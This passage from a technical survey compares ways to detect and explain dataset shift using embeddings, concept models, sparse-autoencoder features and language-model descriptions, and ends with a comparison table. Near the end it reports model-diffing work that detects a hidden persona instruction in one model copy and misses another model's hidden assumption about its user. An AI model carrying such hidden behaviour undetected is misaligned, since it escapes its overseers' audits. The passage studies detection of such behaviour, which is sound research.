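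The experiments are a weak test of SAE features. The SAE for the bird photographs had only 32 features and was trained on 915 images, whereas other researchers use SAEs with tens of thousands of features.

### What carries over to concept bottleneck models

In these experiments, a language model derived the concepts directly from the reviews, notes or photographs, not from an embedding. The betting test also works with a CBM's predictions, because a fixed concept predictor computes variables from an input and the monitor can build its witness functions from them. Betting on a few relevant variables instead of hundreds of coordinates should still help.

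The short delays hold for a CBM only if its predictions are accurate. If its sensitivity and specificity for ambiance are both 0.80, the predicted frequency rises from 51 to 73 percent instead of from 52 to 88 percent. One unit bet at the time of the change then takes about 73 reviews to grow to 300, instead of 37.

One comparison monitor was closer to a CBM. It scored each embedding along a fixed direction, the difference between the embeddings of two phrases, such as "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill" and "a photo of a bird". For yellow bills, it was among the fastest after the combination and the concept monitor, but for white crowns it was much slower than the learning monitors. It was also slow on the reviews, even though its phrases described ambiance. Its different betting rule may explain part of the gap in speed. Still, naming the right concept in advance did not make the monitor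 fast when the direction measured that concept poorly.

A language model can also propose a new question in the middle of a stream, whereas a CBM's list of concepts is fixed. But a frozen CBM always gives the same answer for the same input. Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider may replace its language model without notice, and a change in the model's answers could then look like a change in the data. The language model's median cost ranged from $1.64 to $13.59 per stream of 250 to 350 inputs, while a trained concept predictor adds almost nothing to the cost of computing the embeddings.

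### Features learned without names

An SAE learns its variables from the embeddings themselves. It turns an embedding $z$ into a longer vector of features $a$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from them:

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In one common design, $\phi$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat z$ as close to $z$ as possible. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that each feature should ideally stand for one distinct concept, because only a few can be active at once. In the earlier example where politics and anger lay along the two diagonals of a two-coordinate embedding, an SAE could learn a feature for each diagonal. A rise in politics would then change one feature instead of both coordinates. Unlike a rotation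 of the axes, an SAE can also have more features than the embedding has coordinates.

The features start without names, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, name each one by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not. Their SAE has 65,536 features and works on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model used only to process the texts. They record which features are active at any point in each text, then compare two datasets by the difference in how often each feature occurs. As with a language model's answers, the result describes the texts, not the embedding under study.

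They tested the method on film descriptions of different genres and on answers written in different tones. Another language model scored how well the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same property and 0.5 for a related one. The scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. They then compared answers from Grok-4 with those from nine other leading models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Having language models read the answers to find differences cost two to eight times as much as this method, partly because the models had to reread the answers for every new comparison.

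This procedure ranks differences without testing whether chance could explain them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses SAE features as variables in formal tests. The method records whether each of about 10,000 features is present in each text, tests every feature for a difference between two groups, and only then uses a language model to describe the features that differ. An analysis takes about an hour on one GPU.

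Running this many tests reduces power. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent with 500 inputs per domain was 50 percent for a list of 200 concepts. It falls to 18 percent with 10,000 features and 10 percent with 65,536. Carlson limits this loss by controlling the probability of $k$ or more false alarms instead of the probability of any. A simple correction of this kind multiplies the Bonferroni threshold by $k$. With $k = 10$ and 10,000 features, the chance of detection rises to 34 percent, but the analyst must accept that up to nine of the findings may be false. Carlson's own procedure also accounts for how the features vary together, which can raise power further.

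A CBM may predict a named concept inaccurately, while an SAE feature may have a description that doesn't fit it. A bad description would mislead the reader about what changed, even if the test result were significant. Carlson notes that the descriptions supplied with an SAE are usually poor for data unlike its training data. The method therefore generates new descriptions from the texts under study and checks whether each one predicts where its feature occurs in held-out texts.

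*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) applies SAEs to CLIP embeddings of images. It compares the distribution of each SAE feature in the two sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and names the feature with the closest of 20,000 English words. Like a concept set, the SAE may lack a feature for the property that changed. The method therefore also uses a domain classifier to pick the ten images most typical of each set, and a language model to describe how their captions differ.

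Their benchmark uses pairs of photograph collections that share a subject but differ in one less common object. For example, both show dogs, but one includes some with motorcycles and the other some with surfboards. The object usually appears in 5 to 50 percent of the images. Five SAE features gave an average similarity of 0.548 between the correct word and the closest proposal, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Five descriptions from the second search gave 0.615, and three features plus two descriptions gave 0.678. VisDiff, an older method based on captions, scored 0.298 and took 5.4 hours, compared with 0.96 hours for the SAE features.

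Despite an average similarity of 0.548, the five SAE proposals included the exact word only 24 percent of the time, although some of the other proposals were reasonable, such as "pasture" for a set with horses. In a larger experiment, Flora and colleagues split more than a million ImageNet photographs into two halves and removed a different category from each. The average similarity was 0.41. Computing the embeddings took about ten hours on one graphics processor, and each comparison then took a few minutes. The method always returns its highest-ranked features, so it would also name differences between two random samples from the same collection.

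SAE features can reveal damage that a summary of the whole embedding misses. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) compared image generators before and after modification. One modification, meant to remove nudity, barely changed the FID, a standard measure that compares the means and covariances of image embeddings. But when they used the generated images to recognize ordinary objects, accuracy fell by as much as 18.9 percentage points for a single class. They also compared SAE features across 10,000 prompts and found that most modifications shifted some concepts strongly, while changing only the random seed did not.

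### Describing the difference in free text

The analyst can also ask a model to describe how two datasets differ, without first listing variables. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, which does this for images. A language model reads captions of 20 images from each set and proposes differences. CLIP then scores every image in both sets against each proposal, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the sets. On the hardest part of a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets, the top-ranked proposal was right 61 percent of the time, and at least one of the top five was right 80 percent of the time.

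VisDiff drops proposals that fail a t-test at the 0.05 level. This does not control false alarms, because VisDiff tests many proposals and the test data include the images used to generate them.

Newer models have made the first stage easier but have not removed these problems. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) used current models that can take many images directly as input. Its two-stage method scored between 0.56 and 0.73 for its first answer on three sets of traffic images, counting partial matches as half. Accuracy held up until about half of the images were unrelated to the difference, then fell quickly. Rare properties can matter a great deal in traffic, but none of the methods could reliably find differences as rare as ambulances, which make up only 42 of the 784,444 labeled vehicles in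 one driving dataset.

They also mixed each pair of sets until no real difference remained. A model that compared samples of both sets in one step still output the original difference 35 percent of the time. It had probably detected two kinds of image and assigned each to one of the sets. The second stage largely prevents this mistake because the scores average out over the full sets.

An analyst can test free-text descriptions on fresh data too. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare a language model before and after a modification. One model reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two versions differ. Another model scores how well each answer to new prompts fits that description, without being told which version wrote it. A rank test compares the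 two versions' scores, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all descriptions.

In a check of the procedure, one of two copies of a model received a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. Averaged over the personas, about 99 percent of the proposed descriptions passed the test, and a score based on them ranked an answer from the right copy above one from the other copy 94 percent of the time. But only 65 percent of the descriptions matched the persona. Most of the others named related but vaguer traits, and they still separated the two copies 90 percent of the time. A significant result therefore shows that a description distinguishes the two datasets, though a more accurate description may exist.

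Whether SAE features or free-text descriptions written by a language model work better depends on the kind of difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on answers from pairs of language models, using 1,000 prompts to find differences and 500 others to check them. The methods were about equally accurate, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported an advantage for SAEs. When a new version of Gemini began using more tables, the free-text description was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method identified the vertical bars and hyphens that form a table. Only the free-text method detected that another model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at detecting specific symbols and formatting, such as mathematical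 notation.

Both methods missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was female, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. A test on that model's own embeddings might have found it. The earlier sarcasm example was the reverse case, since the property was plain in the text but absent from the embedding.

### The options side by side

The table applies when the analyst chooses the variables before the test or tests them on fresh data. "Labels" means labels for named properties. It excludes labels for the domain an input came from, since every method needs those.

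| Variables | What they can detect | Power | What a rejection means | Labels needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates, tested separately | Changes in single coordinates | Low if the shift is spread over many coordinates | At least one unnamed number has shifted | None | Misses changes in how coordinates vary together |
| Whole embedding, tested jointly | In principle, any change the embedding represents | Good for broad changes, weaker for narrow ones | The embeddings differ in some way | None | Does not explain the change |
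| Named concepts from a CBM | Listed properties that the embedding represents | High for a few accurately predicted concepts | The predictions changed, and so did the property if fidelity is equal and leakage is absent | Labels to train the predictor, and human labels from both domains to check it | Wrong, contaminated or missing concepts |
| Concepts answered by a language model | Properties the model can recognize in the data | High for narrow changes, lower for broad ones | The model's answers changed | None for training, but human labels to check the answers | Errors that differ between domains, or a change in the model itself |
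| SAE features | Properties that have a learned feature | Reduced by thousands of tests | A feature changed, and its name needs separate evidence | None for training, but descriptions of the features that changed | Misleading names and missing features |
| Free-text descriptions | Differences that a model notices in a sample | Low for rare properties | The description distinguishes the domains | None, but human checks of important findings | Overlooks rare changes or settles for a vague description |
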